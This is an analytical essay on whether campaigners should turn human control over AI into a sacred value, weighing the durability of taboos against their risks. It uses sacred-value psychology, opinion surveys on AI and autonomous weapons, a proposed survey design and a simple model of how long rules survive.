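# Should Advocates Try to Make Human Control over AI Sacred? Weighing the Risks against the Durability

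## What it would mean to make human control over AI sacred

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of people to direct, correct and switch off the systems that act on their behalf. Governments and companies mostly treat it as a safeguard, valued for the harm it prevents. Some advocates want people to go further and refuse to trade it for money, speed or convenience, much as they refuse to sell votes or children. Social psychologists call a value held in this way sacred, whether or not it is religious. Sacralization means creating such a value deliberately, through a campaign.

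Suppose a hospital has one free bed in intensive care and several patients who need it. A supplier offers a system that chooses between them in seconds and, in trials on the hospital's own records, was better than the staff at picking the patient who would benefit most. The managers want to buy it, but a senior doctor objects that the decision is not for sale.

Armies face a similar choice over targets. The American AI company Anthropic has already opposed the use of its technology for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, and by May 2026 it was in a legal battle with the US military, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026).

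The doctor holds human control as a sacred value only if no trial result could change her mind and she finds it faintly indecent that the managers are asking. Her sentence could also mean that she distrusts the trials or thinks the gain too small. In either case, better evidence or a better system would change her mind.

### Values that people refuse to weigh

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), gives the standard definition of a sacred value. A value is sacred when a moral community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and so refuses to compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Examples in the paper include the fundamentalist's faith in God, but also the liberal's commitment to racial equality and the radical libertarian's to individual autonomy. In the paper's words, "to compare is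 to destroy", so the refusal covers thought as well as action. Most people would think a mother had done something wrong if she worked out a fair price for her child, even if she then declined to sell.

This gives three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when the hospital pays extra for software that makes fewer mistakes in the cleaning rota. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good. If human authority over the intensive-care bed is sacred, giving it up to save on salaries is taboo. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. If the system would save patients whom the doctors would lose, whoever decides must sacrifice either human authority or human lives.

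People judge a decision-maker very differently depending on whether they think the trade-off is taboo or tragic. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 participants a story about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. The researchers also varied how long Robert deliberated and what he chose, then measured participants' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7. In the taboo version, outrage was 1.51 when Robert saved Johnny at once, 3.43 when he saved Johnny after long thought, and 5.71 when he thought long and kept the money for the hospital. In the tragic version, deliberation instead reduced outrage, from 4.37 for a quick decision to 3.18 for a slow one, whichever boy he saved.

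The type of trade-off also affects how hard people find it to decide. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) asked 84 students in Zurich to make such choices themselves, for instance between flood protection for a village and a facelift for its square. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the taboo choices averaged 2.34, the routine ones 2.89 and the tragic ones 5.25. The difference between taboo and routine choices should be read with some caution, because it is small and the routine scenario, a job offer, involved something the students held partly sacred. The tragic choices were clearly harder than both. People can easily refuse to give up a sacred value as long as they would gain only ordinary goods in return.

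That matters a good deal for the doctor. "Not for sale" is a complete answer to a supplier who offers savings, but hardly answers one who offers fewer deaths, because that offer isn't only about money. Suppliers can choose which offer to stress, and the choice probably works. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The same weakness appears in war. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that a taboo on a weapon can lose its hold over individual decision-makers when it conflicts with another norm they feel bound by. An officer who thinks an autonomous system would spare his own soldiers, or civilians, faces that kind of conflict.

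People also draw the boundary in different places. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited students from American political groups and asked them about buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights, among other things. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only a dozen, barely minded. Following the anthropologist Alan Fiske, the researchers argue that a trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies market pricing to a relationship that people think should run on other terms, such as family care, equal citizenship or legitimate authority. A campaign for human control would therefore have to persuade people that decisions about beds, bail or targets belong to one of those relationships. Some people may not need persuading, since surveys suggest that they already see certain uses of AI this way.

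### Approving, stopping, governing

So far "human control" has stood for a single thing, and it covers at least three.

One meaning of human control is approval, where a person says yes or no to each decision before it takes effect. Engineers call this a human in the loop. Another is correction, where people watch a system that runs by itself and can stop it or change it. Engineers call this a human on the loop. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists both among the traditional models of oversight and treats them as useful but partial. The widest meaning is self-government, where a society decides for itself what AI may do and keeps the power to change that decision later. In this sense, the people in control are citizens, most of whom will never work as operators.

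Human approval and human correction can each exist without the other. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer in this sense need not approve every decision. For example, a bank may let software block thousands of suspicious card payments an hour while keeping staff who can shut the software down. A clerk who must click "accept" before each benefit payment goes out does approve every decision, but may have neither the time nor the knowledge to catch a mistake.

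Self-government is separate from operators' control. In a country where a doctor signs every triage decision and every system has a working off switch, a handful of companies could still decide what those systems aim at. Its people would control AI in both of the operators' senses but would have lost some of their self-government. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, raised this worry in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that control of such powerful tools must not stay with a select few. Requiring operators' control can also conflict with self-government. An electorate might vote, after a long and well-informed debate, to let software decide routine bail applications, and a sacred rule of personal approval would forbid what it had chosen.

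A campaign that declares "human control" sacred without saying which kind therefore creates a tragic trade-off between the kinds its slogan covers. Its opponents will quickly notice this, and they can use the campaign's own words to defend an automated bail court in the name of democracy, or a clerk's click without any real review in the name of human approval.

Choosing among the three kinds of control is difficult, though. Approval is the easiest to turn into a taboo, because people need to recognise a breach before they can be outraged by it, and anyone can see whether a person made the decision. It also has the most obvious practical drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it as the strongest form of control but the slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping under a heavy caseload. Correction scales better, but outsiders can rarely tell whether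 the person at the stop button has the authority to press it. Self-government may matter most, but it is the vaguest of the three, and it is hard to feel disgust at a gradual loss of collective choice.

### A ladder from technical standard to sacred value

Whichever kind of control a campaign picks, it can ask people to commit to that control more or less firmly. These degrees of commitment differ mainly in what would count as a reason to make an exception.

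| Strength | What it looks like for human control | What can justify an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Engineers build in a stop function and train someone to use it | Evidence that another safeguard works better |
| Law | A statute requires oversight of certain systems | An amendment or a legal exemption |
| Moral norm | People blame those who leave grave decisions to software | A good enough reason, such as an emergency |
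| Sacred value | People find the proposal itself offensive | No ordinary good; at most another sacred value |

On the least sacred view, human control is justified only by its results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and others, describes oversight as one layer of safety in a larger risk management system and acknowledges that oversight cannot deal with every risk. Someone who thinks this way would remove the human overseer from a task without guilt if the overseer caused more accidents than he prevented.

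Law takes that decision away from the engineer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads this as requiring more than having a human somewhere in the process. But a legislature can amend the law, and a company can comply without believing in the rule.

The step from moral norm to sacred value is the least obvious. Someone who holds a moral norm against breaking promises will still break one to drive a stranger to hospital, because she decides that the stranger's need matters more. Someone with a sacred value objects to weighing it against other things at all. Tetlock's hospital director illustrates this, since participants judged him more harshly for hesitating even when he made the choice they wanted.

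People can treat a rule as a moral absolute before any law backs it. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on machines that target human beings autonomously. They were still asking governments to begin negotiating a binding instrument, according to the statement as quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). That month the Jesuit scholastic and aid worker Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, also called for a treaty that did not yet exist. States' next chance to act is a review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

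Tetlock and colleagues add in a footnote that their definition concerns what a community professes, and that its members' actual choices may not match. Someone who calls human control sacred is making a claim about how people ought to treat it, and people may not treat it that way in practice.

### Who already speaks this way

Some of the strongest language comes from the Catholic Church. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI, writes of "sacred boundaries" around life and death. He would bar AI systems from lethal decisions without exception, in war, in the courts and in health care, and he says that depriving a person of liberty must also remain "a human burden". This is approval, in the terms used above, and it would seem to cover a system that set bail or allocated the last ventilator.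 He is less clear about advice, and does not settle who made the decision if software ranks the patients and a tired doctor accepts the ranking.

Benanti is oddly more flexible about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human faculties. He says its development cannot go ahead without clear public consent and a broad, verified scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Those conditions are demanding, but evidence could satisfy them. So he treats the single lethal decision as sacred but would allow what may be the largest transfer of power in history, given proof and a public mandate. This fits his view that AI should remain a tool and never become a master, since a superintelligence that people could demonstrably control might still count as a tool.

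Pope Leo XIV has made a similar position official teaching. He signed his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo XIV writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable and that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to technology. He also insists that those who design, authorise and use military systems remain accountable for the consequences.

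Outside that core, Leo argues in an ordinary, revisable way. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick points to Leo's view that AI is not "inherently evil", though not morally neutral either, and to his call for "adequate regulatory tools". Such regulation involves weighing, and Leo openly ranked one good above another, without invoking a taboo, when he wrote on 30 October 2026 that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one that nobody can adequately foresee or control.

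Leo's wording also shifts between kinds of control. The encyclical's ban on entrusting lethal decisions to technology seems to require human approval. In October he asked that decisions on life, freedom and the use of force stay subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". A commander who watches a swarm of drones and can call it off might meet the October wording while breaching the encyclical's. In the same message Leo spoke of a responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, reject applications of AI, which is closer to self-government. A pope can leave this ambiguous, but treaty drafters in Geneva need to specify which kind of control they mean.

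In *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider offers five candidate taboos, mostly about manners and work. They would forbid passing on a chatbot's raw output, asking for more attention than you gave, giving bots personlike names, promoting a project with fewer than two human participants, and requiring others to automate their work. The last comes closest to a claim about power, specifically the employer's. None of the five would preserve anyone's ability to stop or correct an AI system. Schneider is not sure he would ultimately stand behind them, and he says he is no great fan of human supremacy over machines.

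Schneider offers a better general defence of taboos than the churchmen do. He observes that people who use AI heavily tend to think they are the careful ones, so a rule that lets each person judge when the risk is real will fail for exactly those people. Cultures therefore deliberately ban more than the dangerous behaviour itself, as religions that feared idol worship banned even statues that nobody was worshipping. In the hospital, this argument supports the doctor's stubbornness, because the managers will always have a reason why this particular system is safe, and they will sometimes be wrong. Schneider also acknowledges that taboos inhibit exploration, that their logic can be wrong, that people enforce them with shunning or worse, and that those who keep them may forget what they were for.

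The argument for accepting that drawback is durability. People abandon ordinary rules when circumstances make them hard to keep, but in several experiments participants refused money to compromise a sacred value and resented the offer. Making human control sacred also carries four risks. A sacred rule may block automation that would save lives. It may become associated with one political party, leading the other to reject it. The moral pressure behind it may turn people against the cause whatever their politics. And the public may end up defending a human approval step that has no effect on the outcome. Does the added durability justify these risks?

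## How to tell whether people already treat human control as sacred

Before deciding whether durability is worth the risks, an advocate should find out what people already hold sacred. If most people would refuse to give up human control for any amount of money, a campaign to make it sacred would run the risks and gain very little. They might also hold something else sacred, such as keeping machines out of art and medicine altogether, in which case the campaign could strengthen the wrong value. About eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, according to AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. But ordinary polls like this don't settle the question, because people can want something very much and still be willing to give it up for enough money.

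### What to ask after "yes"

A pollster can learn more by asking each supporter of human control follow-up questions. Would you keep this view if the system proved safe and beneficial? Would any payment change it? Is it offensive even to ask?

The question about safety identifies people whose objection depends on the facts. In the hospital with one free bed, a nurse who opposes the triage software because she expects mistakes should drop her objection once she believes it makes fewer than the staff do. If she keeps it, her view is consequence-insensitive, meaning she would hold it whatever the facts about harm and benefit. The question about payment shows whether she would exchange human control for an ordinary good. The question about offence separates a sacred value from one that merely has a very high price. A homeowner may turn down every bid for her house without thinking the bidders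 have done anything wrong.

If a survey doesn't define "beneficial", the word could mean lives saved or a lower bill, and the results will mix two kinds of people. Someone who gives up human control to save lives has made a tragic trade-off and may still refuse every offer of money, while someone who gives it up for a lower bill has traded it for money.

### How many Americans moralize AI

Psychologists have already asked Americans questions of this kind about AI in general. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, reports four studies. The first analysed the moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that the American press moralized AI about as much as it did vaccines and genetically modified organisms, two technologies with long histories of moral opposition. Another version of the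 abstract adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But readers may not share the tone of the headlines.

The psychologists then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several AI applications. Only a minority opposed each one outright, from 6% to 44% depending on the application. Most of those opponents showed three signs of a moral motive. They would keep their view even if the consequences changed, they thought a small amount of the practice was as wrong as a large amount, and they thought it was wrong whatever the local custom.

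Most opponents may still be a minority of the whole sample. Even for the least popular application, most of the 44% who opposed it could be as little as 23% of the sample. Inzlicht likewise calls the moralizers "a minority despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), an essay that also criticises Inzlicht's own view of moralizing.

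The result also may not hold for every kind of AI. An earlier version of the preprint, which had only two studies, covered four applications. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, but not for chatbots.

Opponents who say that proof of safety would not move them may also be expressing doubt that the proof would be honest, rather than a principle. Someone who has read about a dozen failed systems may still picture them when asked about a perfectly safe one. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling respondents who ran the safety trials and asking afterwards whether they believed the results.

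Asking people for their reasons does not solve this problem. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts people's written answers into cost-benefit reasoning, which looks at outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which finds value in an action or entity itself. Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues found that moralizers typically defended their opposition in pragmatic language. Sorting answers by the reasons given could therefore miss a sacred value in someone who complains about errors but would object just as firmly without them.

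The psychologists also tested whether people have one attitude to AI or several. They used structural equation modelling, a method that compares different explanations for why people's answers are correlated. A single underlying factor explained the answers best, so a person who moralizes one application tends to moralize the others. If people judged each application by its own risks and benefits, their views of AI art would do little to predict their views of legal AI.

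Still, people find some applications worse than others. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 587 Americans about 100 applications and found that moral acceptance varied widely from one to the next. The two results are compatible because people can differ in how harshly they judge AI applications overall and still agree on which are worst.

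The fourth study looked at behaviour. The psychologists went back to earlier participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a grading task in which using AI would sometimes have benefited them. Each increase of one standard deviation in a participant's earlier moralization score went with a 42% drop in AI use. The survey answers are therefore hard to dismiss as talk, because they predicted what people did months later, sometimes to their own disadvantage. This doesn't prove that the attitude was moral, since people who simply distrust AI would also avoid it.

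### Objecting to AI and defending human control

In these studies, some Americans moralize AI itself, which is different from moralizing human control over it. An illustrator who thinks AI-generated pictures are theft, for example, would object just as much to an image generator that people could easily stop or correct.

The reverse attitude, relaxed about AI but strict about control, seems common. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. It found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who gets a job, a loan, college admission, parole or priority for medical treatment. The respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample, though the researchers weighted the sample to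 match the population.

The most informative respondents are those who would let AI assist with a decision but not make it (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). Because they accept AI's help, their objection must be at least partly about human control. Between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, would not use AI at all. Some of them may want to protect human judgement, while others may just dislike AI, and the survey answer doesn't distinguish between them. Neither answer shows whether a better system or a large saving would change a respondent's mind.

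A campaign for human control could recruit quickly by appealing to people who object to AI itself on moral grounds, because they are already angry. But if a hospital offered to let software rank patients while a doctor made the decisions, the campaign should be willing to accept, and many of these recruits would feel betrayed. The campaign would also have put off people who use AI every day but would never let it decide who gets parole.

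### Lethal autonomy in nine countries

Military AI is the obvious place to look for a sacred value about control itself. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for them in January 2026. It had 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

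They measured what they call principled opposition to lethal autonomy by asking respondents to rate their agreement with three statements on seven-point scales: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable.

Participants also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three were nonlethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identified targets for future air strikes, suggested ways to attack during combat, or detected and destroyed enemy units with no human intervention. The researchers could then check whether people who agreed with the three statements also rated the nonlethal uses as less appropriate.

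Principled opposition was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon, but not broadly with support across all six uses combined. The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country. For the other uses, people seemed to rely on their general opinion of AI. Support was highest among those who thought AI was good for society, followed by those with hawkish views on military force. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use, but found the opposite, perhaps because some respondents think their country had better have a technology that is dangerous.

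Together with the American studies, this suggests that people easily carry a feeling about AI in general from one use to another, but apply a principle about control mainly to cases like the one that provoked it. This is partly good news for advocates, because the principle already exists in nine quite different countries and doesn't seem to come with general hostility to military AI. But people may not apply the principle to many other military uses of AI. A respondent can condemn a machine that fires by itself and be fairly comfortable with one that proposes attacks to an officer who has seconds to consider each.

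The three statements also don't show that the principle is sacred. Words like "never" and "morally unacceptable" express conviction, but respondents didn't have to weigh the principle against any benefit of giving it up. Someone who agreed with all three statements might or might not accept an autonomous weapon that killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, or one that cost half as much as a crewed system. Jungherr and colleagues deliberately left out such conditions, and they cite earlier research by Horowitz and Maxey in which some opposition to autonomous weapons was a moral conviction and some depended on how people expected the weapons to perform.

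### When "never" is softer than it sounds

People lose nothing by telling a pollster that no sum would change their minds. Most have also never thought about triage software before being asked, so "never" may mean only that they thought of no exception in the few seconds they spent answering.

An interviewer can ask people who say software should "never" assign a hospital bed whether they would allow it after an earthquake, when the hospital is full and every doctor is in surgery. Many would presumably say yes. That alone doesn't show that they place little value on human control, because lives are at stake and they have made a tragic trade-off. The interviewer can learn more by asking about two patients who are equally ill and equally likely to benefit, so the doctor would toss a coin. May the software toss it for her, to save ten minutes of paperwork? Anyone who agrees has let a machine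 decide who gets the bed in return for a little convenience.

Small probabilities cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the software only advises, but a fault might let it assign a bed unnoticed once in a million admissions. The hospital could remove that risk with a second check costing $1,000,000 a year. If no amount of money can justify letting a machine decide, the hospital should pay for the check. Most people would probably keep the money, accepting a tiny loss of human control in exchange for an ordinary good.

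Defenders of the sacred value can reply that refusing to sell something doesn't commit people to protecting it no matter what they must give up. Parents who would never sell a child still accept the small risk of driving their children to the beach for a day out. People refuse the deliberate, visible exchange, and Tetlock defined sacred values by what communities profess in any case. This reply works, but if the taboo covers only visible exchanges, people may lose control through many small risks and unnoticed defaults without ever feeling that anyone has broken the taboo.

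The grading task shows roughly how far a strong attitude can be from total refusal. If the 42% drop holds at that level, someone whose moralization score was one standard deviation above average still used AI more than half as much as the average participant. A person with that score may not have said "never", but an advocate who finds that 30% of the public say they would "never" give up human control still should not expect all of them to refuse when refusing becomes inconvenient.

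### A survey in five questions

An advocate could run a better test at modest cost. The questions should cover one decision and one kind of control, such as a doctor's approval of who gets the last intensive-care bed.

1. May software rank the patients, if a doctor then makes the decision?
2. May the software make the decision itself, without a doctor's approval?
3. Suppose independent trials showed that the software chose exactly as well as the doctors. May it make the decision itself now?
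4. Suppose the hospital would also save money, which it could spend only on a nicer lobby and cheaper parking. Is there any saving for which you would allow it?
5. The board of another hospital received that offer, studied it for a month and then refused. What do you think of the board?

Question 3 makes the software exactly as good as the doctors because, if it saved more patients, the respondent would have to weigh human control against lives. Question 4 restricts the savings to the lobby for the same reason. If the hospital could spend the money on nurses, a thoughtful respondent might accept the deal because more nurses would save lives, while still refusing to give up human control for anything less. The lobby serves the same purpose as the facelift for the village square in Hanselmann and Tanner's experiment.

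Question 5 measures offence indirectly. Respondents may not want to tell an interviewer that his question is indecent, but they will readily criticise a board. As with Robert, the hospital director, the hesitation matters as well as the choice. Someone who holds human control sacred should mind that the board needed a month to decide.

Here are four invented respondents.

| Respondent | 1. Software advises | 2. Software decides | 3. As good as doctors | 4. Any saving | 5. The board | Reading |
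|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Strong preference |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it were enormous | It was right to look into it | Moral conviction |
| Teacher | Yes | No | No | No | It should be ashamed of having considered it | Sacred value: human control |
| Illustrator | No | No | No | No | It should be ashamed of having considered it | Sacred value, perhaps about AI |

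The accountant may feel strongly enough about triage software to write to his member of parliament. But he objected because the software might choose badly, and once the trials convince him that it doesn't, he no longer sees a need for the doctor's approval.

The nurse thinks letting software decide is wrong even when it decides well, perhaps because she believes patients are owed a decision made by someone who can answer for it. But she weighs that wrong against other things, and an enormous saving outweighs it. A respondent who refused every saving but thought the board had behaved sensibly would also belong here, since she may think no lobby is worth that wrong.

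Only the teacher passes every test for treating human control as sacred. She is content for software to advise, so she has nothing against the technology. She rejects both the exchange and the month of thinking about it. Asking her about the coin-toss example next would show how far her refusal extends.

The illustrator and the teacher give the same answers after the first question, so a survey without that question could not distinguish them. To find out what the illustrator is defending, the interviewer could replace the software with a printed points table that staff must follow without using their own judgement. If she objects just as strongly to the table, she cares about human judgement after all, but if the table doesn't bother her, her objection is to AI specifically.

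An advocate should repeat the survey for the other kinds of control, since the answers may well differ. The teacher might refuse to sell a doctor's approval but accept a contract that lets only the supplier change the software. For self-government, question 2 could ask whether a city may sign away its right to drop the system later, and question 4 could offer the city a discount for doing so. Some respondents should also get the questions about money before those about safety, in case the offer of money makes people stubborn on later questions.

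These counts help advocates decide whether to try to make human control sacred. If many people are like the teacher, advocates can defend a value that people already hold instead of campaigning to create it. If most are like the accountant, their support depends on the software being worse than the doctors, and good trial results could end it within a year. A public made up mostly of people like the illustrator would tempt advocates most, because it would loudly support human control. But that support would end once someone proposed a well-supervised machine.

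## How much longer a sacred rule lasts than an ordinary one

People like the teacher are valuable to a campaign because they should be hard to wear down. A hospital that wants a doctor to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed has to keep that rule through every budget and every sales visit. An AI supplier can be turned down for ten years and still make the sale in the eleventh. A few years later, the hospital may find it hard to go back, because the staff who knew how to make the decision will have left.

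### What a lower failure rate is worth

The annual failure rate, h, is the chance that people will abandon a rule or deprive it of all effect during a year, given that it was in force when the year began. If h stays constant, the rule survives one year with probability 1 − h and T years with probability (1 − h)^T.

| Annual failure rate | Chance of surviving 20 years | Years until survival is no better than a coin toss |
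|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 5% | 36% | 14 |
| 1% | 82% | 69 |

Cutting a rule's yearly chance of failing from 5% to 1% makes little difference in the first year, when the rule would probably survive anyway, but it more than doubles the chance that the rule lasts 20 years.

The rate may also rise as AI systems get better and cheaper. A rule that costs the hospital almost nothing today could look extravagant in ten years. If h starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year, the rule has only about a 10% chance of lasting 20 years, slightly worse than if the rate had been 10% all along. Advocates therefore need a rule that people won't become more willing to drop as the offers improve.

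### Why a better offer may not work

Making a rule sacred could keep the rate down because people then refuse to calculate whether a trade is worthwhile, punish anyone who proposes one, and become more stubborn when offered money.

Suppose the hospital's managers think a doctor's approval is worth about $2 million a year. They will turn down a system that saves $1.5 million and buy one that saves $2.5 million. If they have a price, a supplier whose costs keep falling will eventually reach it. If they refuse to put a price on the doctor's approval, the supplier will get no closer to a sale by doubling his offer, and would have to talk about lives instead of money.

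Punishment works earlier, before anyone has made an offer. A manager who suggests selling the doctor's authority loses the respect of colleagues. Other managers notice and keep similar ideas to themselves, so the board never has to vote on them. People were outraged when Robert, the hospital director, hesitated, and they also wanted to punish him. Tetlock and colleagues asked, for example, whether he should lose his job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the wish to punish him rose from 1.66 when he saved Johnny quickly to 3.13 when he thought for a long time first, almost as high as the 3.35 he got for quickly keeping the money. A director who expects this treatment gains little by studying the offer carefully and then refusing it, so he does better to make sure nobody sends it to him.

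People may also punish those who fail to object. In their experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists what they thought of a student politician who would not oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. Participants who were more outraged by taboo trade-offs tended to think worse of the politician, though the correlations were modest.

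The same experiment suggests that attacking a sacred value can lead more people to defend it. The researchers asked participants whether they would volunteer to fight a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 4.35 if they got this request first and 5.68 if they had already read a list of taboo trade-offs. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The researchers suggest that just thinking about such trades made people feel contaminated, but they acknowledge that the list may instead have convinced participants that the threat was real. Either effect would help the doctor, because each attempt to buy her authority would bring her allies. However, the students only had to say they would volunteer, not give up any of their time.

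The last and most surprising mechanism is that someone with a sacred value may take an offer of money as an insult and resist harder. Someone with an ordinary preference may also refuse the offer, but it shouldn't make her more opposed. If people with sacred values do react this way, a supplier who keeps raising his offer could make the rule safer.

### Paying people to give up land

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this on people who had far more at stake than students reading about a hospital. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, they surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some ruled it out however great the benefit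 to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists, and it included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read about one of three hypothetical peace deals. Under the basic deal in one settler experiment, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. In one student experiment, the Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The payment was $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. For the symbolic concession, Israel would formally declare that it gave up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

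Adding the extra benefit made participants who opposed compromise without being absolutists less outraged by the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

The symbolic concessions calmed the absolutists. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by almost half among the students, and the odds of strong support for a violent response fell by three quarters among the settlers. Participants didn't seem to become more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were probably responding to the gesture itself.

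In another experiment with settlers, the extra benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism, rather than money. Support for violence still rose among the absolutists. This result doesn't fit well with the view that people give up a sacred value once lives are at stake. Perhaps the settlers saw the promise of peace as another bribe, or perhaps they didn't believe it. A doctor might react in either way to a supplier who promises fewer deaths, though she could check his trials.

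The study is good evidence that money can backfire, because the researchers assigned the deals at random. But most of the statistical tests were one-tailed, which makes a positive result easier to get because only an effect in the predicted direction counts. The researchers also had no control over who was an absolutist, and people who already regard land as sacred may differ in many ways from people who learn from a campaign to call human control sacred. Finally, the researchers measured anger only once, so the study doesn't show that absolutists hold out for longer.

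Resistance has been long in some historical cases and short in others. The clearest long case in Atran and Axelrod (2008), *Reframing Sacred Values*, is that of the Lakota Sioux. The US government has claimed ownership of the Black Hills since 1877, and the Sioux, although poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation because they regard the land as part of who they are.

Israel's refusal to deal with West Germany ended much sooner. The new state badly needed money, but its leaders thought any official contact with Germany was morally unacceptable and would not ask for compensation for the property of murdered Jews. They insisted that Germany first publicly express contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in September 1951, three years after Israel's founding. Atran and Axelrod call his statement half-hearted, but it was enough to begin a reconciliation, and reparations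 followed.

People who would refuse money to give up a sacred rule may therefore still give it up in return for a symbolic gesture. A software supplier has few sacred values of its own to sacrifice, so it would struggle to make a gesture like Adenauer's. A government could do so more easily, by solemnly recognising in law that patients deserve human judgement and asking the doctors in return to accept software that assigns the beds.

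People can also keep a sacred value while changing what it requires. Atran and Axelrod describe how Israeli leaders reinterpreted the historical extent of "The Land", first to justify claims on Gaza and later to justify leaving it. Anyone estimating h for human control should therefore count the failures of a particular rule, such as one requiring a doctor's approval for each bed, because politicians may go on praising human control long after that rule is gone.

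### A sacred value about a new technology

Land and Jerusalem have been sacred for a very long time, and a campaign for human control over AI would have to work much faster. The closest evidence that this is possible comes from Iran. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), 1,418 Iranians answered questions about nuclear energy and 579 others answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. The programme counted as sacred for anyone who said Iran shouldn't stop it however great the benefits of stopping, which was 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group.

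Participants then considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some also read that Iran would get $40 billion, and others that it would face further sanctions if it refused. Participants who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less when it included the reward or the threat, although this effect was weak, and they predicted more anger among Iranians if their government accepted it. Neither made a difference to the other participants. The result held up when Dehghani and colleagues took account of how misleading people thought the deal was, so suspicion doesn't seem to explain it.

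The money and the threats didn't clearly backfire among those who held nuclear weapons sacred. The researchers suggest this is because Iranians connected energy more closely with national sovereignty and religion. They may be right, but only 75 people held weapons sacred, too few to rule out a modest effect, and the direct comparison between energy and weapons was inconclusive. The result is still a warning for anyone who relies on surveys, because almost equal shares said "no matter how great the benefits" about energy and about weapons, but only those who said it about energy clearly became more stubborn when someone made an offer.

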